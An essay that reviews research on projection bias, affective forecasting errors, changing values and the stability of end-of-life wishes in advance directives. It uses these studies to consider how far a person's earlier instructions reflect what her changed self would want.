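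These workers were fresh when they made the forecast, but they had also never done 20 counts. To see how much this mattered, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked other people doing the same counts to guess how willing an average worker would be, measured in counts per dollar.

| Who was guessing about whom | Average first guess | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh people about tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 | 50% too high |
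| Tired people about fresh workers | 8.4 | 10.6 | 21% too low |

The fresh people were at a disadvantage both because they were fresh and because they had no experience of the tired state. The tired people had been fresh about twenty minutes earlier, so they had much less reason to be ignorant of the fresh state. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch therefore take 21 per cent as their cleanest measure of projection. If the fresh people projected to the same extent, projection explains 1.4 of their 3.4 counts-per-dollar error, and uncertainty about the task explains the other 2.0.

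Nobody knows whether the same split holds for forecasts about oneself. If it does, projection accounts for roughly 12 of the 30 percentage points, and ignorance about the job accounts for the rest. But people probably know more about their own tolerance for boredom than about a stranger's, which would make projection's share larger. The bonus may also hide some of the error, because a worker could earn it by adjusting her later answer to match her prediction.

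The 30 per cent figure may be partly due to chance. Another group did the same 20 counts without making any prediction, and they were willing to do 20.4 more for $3. The forecast of 22.1 was only 8 per cent higher than that. Making a prediction seems to have left people less willing to work, which the experiment wasn't designed to explain, or else the group that made predictions happened to be less willing anyway. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. The direction of the error is believable, but the exact figure should not carry much weight.

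Perhaps the best evidence for projection comes from people who changed a correct answer. After 5 counts, one group guessed the willingness of fresh workers almost exactly. After 15 more counts, they guessed again about the same fresh workers and lowered their guesses by 19 per cent, which left them about a fifth too low. They had not forgotten some distant experience, and the change lost them money, because the number of guesses close enough to earn a bonus fell by about a quarter.

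A rival explanation is that these people may have learned from the extra counts that the task was worse than it first seemed, and then assumed that fresh workers knew this too. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch accept that this could have contributed, but they point out that it doesn't explain why fresh people overestimated tired workers, since fresh people had no extra knowledge to attribute to others. A sceptic can reply that the fresh people simply didn't know how bad the task was. This would mean the two groups made different mistakes, one knowing too little and the other assuming that others shared its knowledge, while projection bias explains both errors. Projection bias seems the better explanation because it is simpler, but the experiment doesn't rule out the other.

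### Whether practice helps

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people never notice their own bias, though they mention a more realistic possibility. A woman might know that she always buys too much when she shops hungry and still do it every time, because the food in front of her seems worth buying.

In the snack experiment, a substantial gap remained even though office workers get hungry every afternoon. Read and van Leeuwen had picked hunger partly because earlier researchers had used situations that people seldom think about in advance. Experience still helps somewhat. Read and Loewenstein found that people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In the counting experiment, people's guesses about workers in their own state became slightly more accurate with practice, but the improvement disappeared when they had to guess about workers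 in the other state.

People learn what a state is like by going through it, but they don't seem to use all of that knowledge when they are in a different state. A woman who has felt low for three winters may therefore still be a poor judge, in July, of what she will want in January, even though she knows January is coming.

Being confident in a forecast does not make it accurate. In the counting experiment, people did not become surer of their guesses as they gained experience. Those who said at least once that they were extremely confident revised their first guess by 27 per cent after becoming tired, compared with 15 per cent among the rest. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch noticed this difference only after the fact, so it needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because someone who projects heavily will feel that she can learn a lot from her present mood.

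### Coats, convertibles and insurance

People might take more care over larger purchases than over mugs and snacks. Economists have looked for projection bias in markets where the weather changes how attractive a product seems. In theory, a customer who orders a winter coat on an unusually cold day will overestimate how much she will want it later, and may send it back. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that Conlin and colleagues used catalogue data on cold-weather clothing to estimate α between 0.31 and 0.50. Augenblick and Rabin obtained a similar range, 0.27 to 0.53, from an experiment in which tired workers signed up for less future work than fresh ones. They warn that their estimate depends on strong assumptions about how the effort of working grows.

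At 0.31, the woman choosing between care at home and a care home would narrowly make the wrong choice, expecting values of 5.55 and 5.45. At 0.27, she would choose correctly. The estimates are impressively close given how differently the researchers arrived at them, but their range is too wide for us to predict her particular answer.

Busse and colleagues found that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day than on an overcast or rainy one. This could be projection, with buyers imagining that they will enjoy an open roof in November as much as they would this afternoon. It could also be salience, with the sun drawing buyers' attention to the roof so that they give it more weight than the boot space or the price, even if they have no view about how much they will enjoy it in November.

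Weather can also give people real information. Chang, Huang and Wang found that people in China were more likely to take out health insurance on days of heavy pollution, and a resident might sensibly learn from such a day how bad the air can get. But buyers were also more likely to cancel during the cooling-off period if the pollution dropped, even though what they had learned about their city was still true. The cancellations therefore count against the idea that people bought because they had learned something new. Like the returned coats, they do little to rule out salience, since clean air may make people think less about their health as easily as it changes their forecast of what they will want.

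A customer with projection bias who has only one chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. Loewenstein and colleagues show that bad purchases become more likely than missed good ones when she can buy on any of several days and can't easily undo the purchase. One day of excessive enthusiasm is then enough for her to buy a convertible she shouldn't, whereas she misses a car she would have enjoyed only if she undervalues it every day. A standing instruction could work in the same way. If a woman can tell her assistant at any time to refuse her future orders for meat, and seldom reviews her instructions, the refusal will tend to date from the day she felt most strongly about meat.

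Some results don't fit the model. Acland and Levy studied habit and projection bias among gym-goers, but März argued in a later comment that a basic effect in their data disappears with the right statistical method. If people's tastes did not change, they had nothing to mispredict. Loewenstein and colleagues themselves mention noise as a possible counterexample. People seem to expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it, so they are wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size.

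People also sometimes expect too much change. Kahneman and Snell found that people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of repeated food and music. Read and Loewenstein found that people choosing several snacks ahead of time wanted more variety than they did when the time came. Loewenstein and colleagues wrote in 2003 that virtually all the evidence they knew of was consistent with projection bias, with noise as the possible exception. That seems too strong, because someone who expects to be sick of a song by the tenth hearing, and isn't, has overestimated how much her taste will change. Software that estimated her α and corrected her forecasts accordingly would make this forecast less accurate.

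### From passing states to lasting values

Hunger, craving and tiredness usually come and go within hours or days. Researchers can observe the same kind of person with and without them, and the person herself has usually experienced both. A woman who gives up meat because she thinks killing animals is wrong may one day stop thinking so, but she can't draw on recent experience to know what that would be like. Adaptation to illness lasts longer than hunger, but it too is mostly a change in how a person feels about her circumstances, and she may keep all her convictions.

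It is also unsafe to apply an estimate of α from coat purchases to moral convictions. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that their formula is unrealistic in assuming the same α for every kind of state, which implies that a person is exactly as bad at imagining thirst as cocaine addiction. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that people may project less when a difference in preferences has little to do with bodily feelings. They add that people may then make a different mistake and fail to consider that someone could see things another way. Someone with a firm moral view may not consider that she could lose it, whereas a hungry shopper knows that she will be full after dinner.

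Even if psychologists measured projection perfectly, the formula would still count any influence of present tastes as a mistake, because it takes the later taste as the correct answer. That is reasonable for a person deciding how much dinner to order, but Pettigrew's method of giving weight to both present and future selves uses the same arithmetic. A woman who forecasts her later values without error, and deliberately gives her present values 40 per cent of the weight, will score care at home at 6 and the care home at 5, just as the woman with a projection bias of 0.4 did. Both will say "keep me at home." Better information about her future tastes would change the mistaken woman's answer, but the other woman already has that information and has decided how far to follow it.

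An observer who sees only the choice can't tell these two women apart. He would have to ask each of them for both a prediction and an instruction, and none of these researchers asked for both. The students with the pretzels and the workers counting symbols made only predictions. The office workers in Amsterdam placed orders, and some of them may have meant the apple as an instruction to stick with it, but the researchers still offered them the chocolate a week later.

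## Follow-up studies of predicted and actual feelings

Psychologists check an affective forecast by asking people how they will feel if something happens, waiting until it does, and then asking how they feel. Ideally the same people answer both times on the same scale. When the event takes a long time to happen, researchers often compare two groups instead, such as assistant professors waiting to hear whether they have tenure and former assistant professors who heard years ago. But the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with forecasting.

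The results matter most for instructions like "keep me at home, I would hate a care home", where the speaker's only reason is a predicted feeling. Wilson and Gilbert divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are very accurate about whether a feeling will be good or bad. They are less accurate about its strength and duration, and they tend to overestimate both, which is called the *impact bias*.

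### Why people expect events to matter more than they do

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of bad news, including a breakup, a failure to get tenure, a lost election and a rejection by an employer. In every study, people overestimated how long they would feel bad.

Gilbert and his co-workers argue that people have ways of making bad news hurt less, such as finding excuses or deciding that they never much wanted the job. They call this a psychological immune system, and say that people leave it out of their forecasts because they don't notice it working. They tested this in the study of job rejection by making some rejections easier to explain away than others. One interviewer's opinion is easier to dismiss than the verdict of a whole panel, and people recovered faster when a single interviewer had turned them down. Beforehand, they had expected to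 feel equally bad either way. This is better evidence than the overestimate alone, because a habit of giving extreme answers would not explain why people failed to predict the difference between the two rejections.

The other proposed cause is *focalism*, thinking too much about one event and too little about everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a football fan who imagines the days after a big win and thinks about the game but forgets his deadlines at work.

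A woman who says she would hate a care home could be making either of two mistakes. She may picture the corridor and the shared dining room but overlook the crossword, the radio and her granddaughter's visits, which would be much the same as before. Or she may picture all of that correctly but not foresee that within two months she would decide her old house had always been too cold.

### What the forecasters thought the question was

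In a typical study, the researcher tells a participant to imagine that her candidate has lost and then asks, "In general, how happy will you feel?" Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that many participants take this as a question about the loss. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general and doesn't mention the result, so she may be thinking about something else. If so, she has predicted how she would feel about the loss but reported how she feels overall, and the two answers would differ even if her forecast was perfect.

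Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine's team asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. On a scale from 1 to 9, half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about his victory. The wording barely affected the predictions, which were 7.43 and 7.50 for Obama's supporters and 3.01 and 3.06 for John McCain's. But it greatly affected how accurate the predictions proved after Obama won. Both camps' predictions of general happiness were too extreme, and those of McCain's supporters were far too extreme. When the researchers asked about the victory itself, McCain's supporters were roughly as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

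Levine and her co-workers also asked another group of students how they had understood the general question. Depending on how the researchers phrased the alternatives, 75 or 81 per cent said they took it to be about the election result. The phrasing may have encouraged this answer, since it repeated more words from the original question than the other alternatives did. But the students who chose it had predicted stronger feelings than the rest before they saw the alternatives.

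A study of exam grades shows how much of the bias a clearer question removes. Some psychology students predicted their general happiness in the usual way. Others first answered two short questions, on how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected. Their average answers were as follows.

| What they predicted and later reported | Predicted | Reported |
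|---|---|---|
| General happiness, asked in the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| General happiness, asked after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Happiness about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the error by roughly two thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. Focalism is an obvious candidate explanation for the rest.

Levine's team then combined the results of 84 studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. On average, people predicted feelings 0.55 standard deviations more intense than those they later reported. The overestimate depended heavily on what researchers asked afterwards and when they asked it.

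| | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had left out many contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and pooled conditions that the original researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report their critics' recalculated figures in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. For feelings about the event, Wilson and Gilbert put the delayed figure at 0.53 and the immediate one at 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. The delayed and immediate averages each come from only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can move the immediate figure from nothing to half a standard deviation, and neither side's number is very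 reliable. The election and exam studies are better evidence because the researchers varied the question and kept the event the same.

One dispute was about what counts as a delay. Levine's team had counted a couple of minutes as one, which Wilson and Gilbert thought absurd, since participants must still have been thinking about the event. To test this, Levine's team asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. Readers who answered as soon as they finished the article averaged 4.33. Those who first answered some dull questions about how well it was written averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes averaged 2.93. Counting a couple of minutes as a delay therefore looks reasonable. But the result also gives Wilson and Gilbert some support, because it suggests that people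 predict how they will feel in the first minute much better than in the third.

Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how they will feel when they think about the event. These feelings can differ from general mood for years. Levine's team cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday mood was no different after the attacks, but they still felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when a researcher asked about them. Similarly, the woman might hate the care home whenever she thinks of her old kitchen but be fairly cheerful most afternoons. "I would hate it" would then be a good forecast of how she feels when she thinks about the move but a poor forecast of her general mood. An assistant that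 knows only that sentence can't tell which of these her instruction depends on.

### Getting the order right and the amount wrong

All these figures compare averages. Forecasts can be wrong on average and still show who will feel worse than whom. If two people expect to score 2 and 4 after a divorce but score 5 and 7, both were three points too gloomy, but their forecasts ranked them correctly. A clinic with a waiting list could still use such forecasts to decide whom to see first.

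Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling looked for this kind of accuracy in the raw data from earlier research. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling concludes that people are not as hopeless as the literature makes them look. That is true, but the accuracy is modest. Levine and her co-workers report an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings across 16 studies. If both follow a bell curve, then when two people make different forecasts, the one who expects to feel better does so about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

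Predictions sometimes match actual feelings much more closely when the question is more specific. In the election study, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.30 when students reported their general happiness and 0.89 when they reported their happiness about Obama's victory. The second figure overstates how well they forecast, because it pools supporters of both candidates and anyone could have guessed that Obama's would be happier. In the exam study, students' forecasts of how they would feel about their grades were almost exactly right on average, but the correlation was only 0.31. Levine and her co-workers suspect that this is because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a fail.

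Predictions can also put people in the wrong order of happiness because people overlook their own dispositions. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) asked people how happy they would be after starting or ending a relationship. Those with an anxious attachment style made much the same predictions as everyone else about starting a relationship, but were less happy once they were in one. The pattern for breakups was weaker. An assistant that corrected everyone's forecast by the average error would not fix this, because the anxious people needed a different correction.

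For an instruction, it usually matters more whether one person has put her own options in the right order. The exam study is the nearest thing here to a test. Of the students who made general forecasts in the usual way, those who went on to get a disappointing grade had expected to be at 4.42 with it, and those who got a pleasant surprise had expected to be at 8.27. Their actual general happiness was 6.36 and 6.55. The order was right, but a predicted gap of 3.85 points had shrunk to 0.19. (Only 11 students in this group did better than they expected, so the second figure is rough.)

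Knowing which future would be happier is enough only for someone with nothing else to consider, and few instructions are like that. A woman who says "keep me at home, even if my daughter has to give up her job" is weighing how much happier she expects to be at home against what her daughter would lose. She may be right that she would be happier at home and still be asking far too much of her daughter, if the real difference is a twentieth of the one she imagines.

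Some forecasts of feelings are accurate even over long periods. Dore and colleagues (2016) used a ten-year study of Americans' memories and feelings about the September 11 attacks, in which people also predicted how they would feel about the attacks later. The predictions were highly accurate over one, two and seven years, both for the overall strength of negative feeling and for the balance of sadness, fear and anger. However, these people were predicting how an existing feeling would change, as a patient does when she has lived with an illness for some time, rather than imagining a new event. They were also asked about their feelings toward the attacks, not their mood in general.

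### Life with an illness or disability

Healthy people expect serious illness and disability to make life much worse than the people who live with them say it is. The physician Peter Ubel has studied this gap for years, often with Loewenstein. Sackett and Torrance found an early example in the 1970s, when they asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up for full health. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. This means ten years on dialysis would be worth about four healthy years to the public and between five and six to the patients.

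The simplest explanation for healthy people's poor forecasts is that they overlook *adaptation*, the gradual return of feelings towards their earlier level. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Ubel and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who recorded their mood many times over a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people had expected dialysis patients' moods to be much worse. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the healthy people had predicted.

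But adaptation is often incomplete. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used German and British surveys that had followed the same people since before they became disabled. Their well-being fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Someone who expects a severe disability to make her less happy is therefore probably right, even if she overestimates how much.

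Patients may also use the rating scale differently. A man who spends three mornings a week on dialysis beside much sicker people may rate his life a 7 and mean a 7 for someone on dialysis. Recording mood from moment to moment reduces this problem because it doesn't ask patients to judge their lives, but their idea of a pleasant afternoon may have changed too. The answers Sackett and Torrance collected are less open to this objection because a year is the same length for everyone. Their weakness is that someone who feels closer to death may value each year more, however he feels day to day.

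That would be a change in what he values, the third explanation. Smith, Ubel and colleagues (2006) found a sign of it in *Misremembering Colostomies?* A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Former patients valued life with a colostomy less than people who still had one, and they can't have been ignorant of what it is like, because they had lived with the bag themselves. The ratings fit two possibilities. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or people may care less about bodily privacy and more about simply being alive while they have to live with a colostomy, then change back once it is reversed.

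The dialysis study makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the scale, and Lucas's study makes it hard to attribute it all to bad forecasts. All three explanations probably contribute, and how much each contributes matters a great deal. Suppose a healthy woman says she would not want dialysis because she would be miserable on it. If the gap comes from bad forecasting, her reason is mistaken. If it comes from the scale, she may be right, and the patients' high ratings would mislead her. If patients' values change, she and they may both be right by their own values, and she faces Pettigrew's problem of how much weight to give a later self.

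### Whether people expect their values to change

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults, recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness, to rate the importance of ten values, such as success, security and hedonism. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers compared the changes people predicted with the changes reported by people ten years older. For instance, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

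The younger groups predicted less change than the older groups reported. The researchers found the same kind of gap in separate studies of personality and of preferences, such as favourite foods, music and hobbies. The gap for values and preferences was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50. The gap for personality was about the same size at every age.

The obvious weakness is that nobody waited ten years to see how much the 30-year-olds changed. Jarrett (2013) complains in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion* that the studies rely instead on people's memories of their former selves. The comparison also mixes up age with date of birth. People of 40 may have changed more in their thirties than today's 30-year-olds will in theirs, and a programme about happiness may attract older viewers who have just been through an upheaval. In one follow-up, 613 people both reported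 and predicted changes in their personality, which deals with the worry that the two groups understood the scale differently, but the study still compares one age group's predictions with another's memories.

Quoidbach and his co-authors checked participants' memories against a separate American survey, in which 3,808 adults took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On an index where 1 means no change, the American adults scored 0.52. The French participants scored 0.51 when their present personality was compared with the one they remembered, and 0.65 when it was compared with the one they predicted. The researchers conclude that people remember roughly the right amount of change and predict too little.

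But people's scores on a short test taken twice, ten years apart, will differ partly because any short test is imprecise. If the test is 80 per cent reliable, a true agreement of 0.65 will show up as 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The predictions would then have been about right, and the memories wrong. The check doesn't rule out this possibility, and it covers only personality. For values, which matter more to someone leaving instructions, the researchers had to rely on memory alone. Their best reply is the study of preferences, which asked for simple facts that people should remember well, such as their best friend's name and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Across all five questions, the older groups still reported more changes than the younger groups predicted. But the researchers give only the combined result, and although few people can have forgotten who their best friend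 was, a favourite food from ten years ago is easier to get wrong.

The science writer Berreby reports another objection, made by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can be sure she will change without knowing how. If each of her five favourite things has a 40 per cent chance of changing over ten years, her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, although she should expect two. Ratings of values have the same problem. If she rates security at 5 today and her rating is equally likely to rise or fall by a point, her best forecast is still 5.

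The researchers had partly anticipated this. They asked 1,163 other people simply how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change, and found the same pattern. But the objection seems to have some force for preferences. In the study of preferences, people answered on a four-point scale from certainly the same to certainly different, which let them show doubt, but the researchers reduced the answers to "same" or "different". With the original scale, the effect was still statistically significant but only about a third as large.

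They also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. Participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while people ten years older said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago next week. This fits the idea that people expect their tastes to last. However, the old favourites could also have got worse over those ten years, and the payments were hypothetical.

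If people do underestimate how much their values will change, they will tend to think that a question beginning "if you stopped caring about this" doesn't apply to them. Some won't leave an instruction, and others may give the first answer that comes to mind. As in the grocery example, though, a considered instruction still stands even if the speaker thought the change very unlikely.

### From feeling to wanting

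Even a perfect forecast of a person's feelings may not determine what she wants. The woman who wants to die in her own house could know that she would be content in a care home and still refuse to go.

In their reply to Wilson and Gilbert, Levine and her co-workers mention parents who lost a child years ago. Such parents may feel extreme distress when they think about the death, but they may rarely think about it, and their mood may otherwise be much as it was before. Telling them this will not make them let their other children play in traffic. Levine's team use the case to argue that the strength of a feeling can matter more than its duration, but it seems to support a stronger conclusion. Even if a drug could spare the parents all grief, they would still keep their children off the road, because they want the children to live and don't only want to spare themselves sadness.

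Other people do want their feelings to decide. "If I turn out to be happy there, leave me there" is a reasonable instruction, and someone who gives it should care a good deal about impact bias.

But a woman who believes the dialysis research may accept that she would probably be happy enough on dialysis and still not want to spend her last years attached to a machine. Better data about patients' moods would give her no reason to change her mind.

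## Advance directives and surveys on whose wishes should be followed

A woman who would refuse dialysis even if she expected to be happy on it can say so in an *advance directive*, a statement of the medical care she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. Although doctors act on them, directives provide less evidence than one might expect about how well people can leave instructions for their changed selves, because a directive seldom has to overrule a patient's current wishes. As long as the woman can decide, she can revoke it and ask for dialysis. It takes effect only when she loses *capacity*, the ability to understand and weigh a treatment decision, and by then she may be unconscious and have no wish that conflicts with it.

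Some patients' earlier instructions conflict with what they now seem to want. Someone with dementia may seem to enjoy a life that, in her directive, she asked doctors not to prolong, and someone in a manic episode may refuse the treatment she asked for when she was well. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people give the same answer when an interviewer asks about the same treatment twice.

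### How often treatment wishes change

The psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart. Each time, they described four serious illnesses and asked whether the person would want each of four life-sustaining treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). During the study, 88 of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital and then gave an extra interview, on average two weeks after going home. They wanted less treatment than they had before the hospital stay. By the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes had almost returned to their earlier level. The drop was larger for CPR and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments.

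People who signed a directive a fortnight after leaving hospital would therefore tend to refuse more treatment than if they had signed it a year earlier or a year later. The dip could be projection bias, if people who still felt weak expected to feel just as weak in the illnesses they were imagining. But they had also just found out what hospital treatment is like, which is a good reason to want less of it. If that was why they wanted less, the dip should have lasted, and it mostly didn't. They may, however, have forgotten what the treatment was like, much as the former colostomy patients may have forgotten how well they coped.

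Wishes look fairly stable in most of the older research, leaving aside the effect of hospital stays. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had followed people over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate the share of wishes that stayed the same, that share was above 70 per cent. Seriously ill patients generally changed their wishes less than older people without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86 per cent of 85 older people in the city of Granada did not change their preferences when they answered the same questionnaire again 18 months later.

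Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They examined 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. The reviewers conclude that doctors should spend less effort recording wishes for later use and more preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes.

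Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali's team counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and when a study gave several figures they used the highest. Patients who are interviewed more often have more chances to change their answers. Suppose every patient has a 10 per cent chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next. After two interviews, 10 per cent will have changed at least once. After four, 27 per cent will have, and after seven, the most in any of the 25 studies, 47 per cent. The same patients could therefore count as evidence of stability in one review and of instability in the other.

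Among the 15 studies that Murali's team rated as good, the share of patients who changed their wishes rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional interview, but did not clearly vary with the length of the study. Fifteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but if wishes drifted slowly as people aged or fell ill, the longer studies should have found more change. It seems more likely that many patients' wishes fluctuate, or that some patients work out a new answer each time they are asked. In one study outside the review, researchers measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it varied with their health and mood.

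In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian and colleagues (2019) asked 104 people with advanced cancer whether they preferred life-prolonging care or comfort care. A month later, 81 per cent gave the same answer, but only 68 per cent gave the same answer throughout follow-up, which lasted up to three months. The changes went in both directions, so a doctor couldn't have corrected the first answers by assuming that patients come to want less treatment as they get sicker.

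Judgments that some conditions are worse than death also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a study in which Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues asked older people to rate various states of health as better or worse than death. Of those who first rated a coma, chronic uncontrolled pain, or being unable to communicate or to reason and remember as worse than death, a quarter to a third later rated it as better than death. Some of this change is probably statistical, because if ratings contain random error, people who gave the harshest ratings the first time will tend to give milder ones the second time, even if their opinions haven't changed. A directive would still record the first rating, along with its random error.

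People often don't notice that they have changed their minds. Gready and colleagues (2000) compared people's earlier and later answers across 35 scenarios, and in 16 of them the answers matched no better than chance. Only 20 per cent of the people whose preferences had changed were aware of it. People who don't know they have changed their minds have no reason to revise their directives. Asking them from memory whether they still agree with a directive is also of little use, because they may believe they have always held their present views.

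A person can notice that her preferences have changed even though her values have not. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, describes a man in his nineties who at first thought it extremely important to support those close to him. After his wife died, this mattered less to him, and the researchers counted his preference as unstable. But he may have cared about his wife as much as before and had nobody left who needed his support. If someone had asked him at the first interview what he would want if she died, he might well have given his later answer. Throughout the study, another participant wanted to stay out of hospital, but she recalled an earlier time when the pain was so bad that she told people to do what they liked. It is unclear from her account whether she would have wanted them to follow her usual wish or take her to hospital.

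An interviewer who asks her about hospital twice and gets different answers still doesn't know which one she wants people to follow. As in the grocery example, she may have foreseen the change and wanted people to follow her earlier answer anyway.

### Patients nobody can ask again

Follow-up studies lose the patients who matter most. Directives take effect when people lose capacity, and interviewers can then no longer ask them what they think of the directive. Others die or become too ill to talk. The 88 people in Ditto's recovery interviews had all left hospital alive and were well enough, about two weeks later, to discuss 16 combinations of illness and treatment. All 104 cancer patients answered again after one month, but only 74 did after two months and 44 after three. Thirty therefore had only one chance to change their answer.

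Murali and colleagues note that a few of the studies they reviewed counted patients lost to follow-up as having stable preferences. A woman who died before her second interview would then be recorded as never having changed her mind. This makes wishes look more stable than they are, but nobody can say by how much. The missing patients were probably sicker than the rest, and it isn't clear whether that made their preferences more or less likely to change. Auriemma's team found that seriously ill people's preferences changed less than those of healthier people, while several of the studies in Murali's review link changes to distress, a recent hospital stay or a misunderstanding of the prognosis.

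### How strictly patients want others to follow their directives

Researchers can ask patients how much weight their present wishes should carry later, instead of measuring whether those wishes last. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients to imagine having advanced Alzheimer's disease and to say whether they would want to continue dialysis or stop. They then asked how much leeway to give the patient's doctor and chosen relative to override that answer if overriding it would be in the patient's best interests.

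| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

The two largest groups were at opposite extremes. The 39 per cent who allowed no leeway meant "stop dialysis" as an order, while the 31 per cent who allowed complete leeway meant it more as information for somebody else to use. A doctor who treated every directive as binding would therefore go against the wishes of at least 42 per cent of these patients, and one who treated every directive as advice would go against the wishes of 39 per cent. The patients also disagreed about what should count in the decision, such as suffering or the cost to the family. Sehgal's team recommended that doctors ask each patient how strictly she wants her directive followed.

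One weakness of the question is its premise that overriding the directive would be in the patient's best interests. It is hard to insist on an instruction after accepting that following it would be bad for you. Some of the patients who refused all leeway may have rejected that premise, either because they thought nothing could be in their interests at that stage or because they doubted that their relatives would judge those interests correctly. The question is also more about other people's judgment than about the patient's own changed wishes. A woman might trust her daughter to override the directive but want everyone to ignore what she herself says once she has dementia.

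In *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*, Puchalski and colleagues (2000) used interviews from two large American hospital projects, one of seriously ill adults and one of people aged 80 or over. The patients said whether, if they lost capacity, they would prefer to have their own stated wishes about resuscitation followed or to leave the decision to their family and physician. Seventy-eight per cent of the 646 seriously ill patients who answered chose family and physician, as did 71 per cent of the 513 older patients.

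These shares are higher than the 61 per cent of Sehgal's patients who allowed any leeway. Offering only two options may explain part of the difference, since a patient who wants her family to follow her wishes in all but exceptional circumstances cannot say so. The kind of decision may also matter, because nobody can foresee the details of an emergency that requires resuscitation, while a dialysis patient already knows a good deal about the treatment she is accepting or refusing, though not about living with dementia.

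Patients may have different reasons for leaving the decision to someone else. A patient may well think that she can't know what she would want, so someone who can see her condition should decide. She may also want to spare her daughter from carrying out a refusal that the daughter finds unbearable, or she may trust her doctor. A better forecast, perhaps from one of the programs that try to predict patients' wishes, would give her a reason to take the decision back only if she had given it up because she doubted her own forecast.

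Patients think of these decisions as a family matter. *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* reports interviews with 400 dialysis patients, half of whom had discussed their wishes about the end of life with relatives, but only 6 per cent with a physician. For future discussions, 91 per cent wanted to include relatives and 36 per cent physicians. The patients were most comfortable with laws that let the family decide if they lost capacity. But choosing who should decide doesn't settle how closely that person must follow the directive, since someone may pick her sister precisely because the sister will carry out the refusal exactly as written.

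Preferences about who should decide may also change. For example, a patient who allows complete leeway in January may allow none by the summer, after watching her brother-in-law overrule his dying wife. Few researchers have studied such changes. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of studies of people in the last year of life, found only three that examined decision-making preferences, while most tracked wishes about particular treatments.

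### Self-binding directives

A *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to overrule the patient's refusal of treatment during a future episode of illness. The second name refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. Such directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes often recur and pass, and between them a patient can look back on several and plan for the next.

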